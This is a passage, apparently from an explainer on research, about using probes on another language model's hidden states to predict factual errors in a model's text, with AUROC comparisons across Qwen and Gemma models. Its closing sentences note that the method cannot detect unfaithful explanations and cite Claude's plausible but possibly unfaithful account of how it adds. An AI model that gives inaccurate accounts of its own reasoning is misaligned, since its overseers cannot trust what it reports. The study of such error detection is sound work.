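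A likely reason is that models trained on similar text tend to be unreliable on the same obscure facts. Another model's uncertainty about a claim then predicts the mistakes of the model that wrote it, without access to that model's computation. This is consistent with the results of the text-only version of State of Thought, which kept part of the method's lead without using the model's hidden states.

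A model's hidden states may still contain some information about its own text that other models' hidden states lack. When Srey and colleagues instead trained the last-hidden-state probes on the short biographies and tested them on other claims from the same collection, the probes did better with the hidden states of the model that wrote the text than with those of either other model. For Qwen3-8B's text, the AUROC was 0.782 with its own hidden states and about 0.75 with those of Qwen3-4B or Gemma. For Gemma's text, it was 0.741 with its own and about 0.70 with those of the Qwen models. But when the probe used attention, Qwen3-4B again matched Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-8B's text. These results allow for an advantage of only a few points, and only on text like the training examples.

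A customer of a closed model could therefore get much of the available signal about correctness by running an open model over the output, but would first need labelled examples to choose a suitable one. The same method can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, describes a correct way to add, so it contains no error for a second model to detect.
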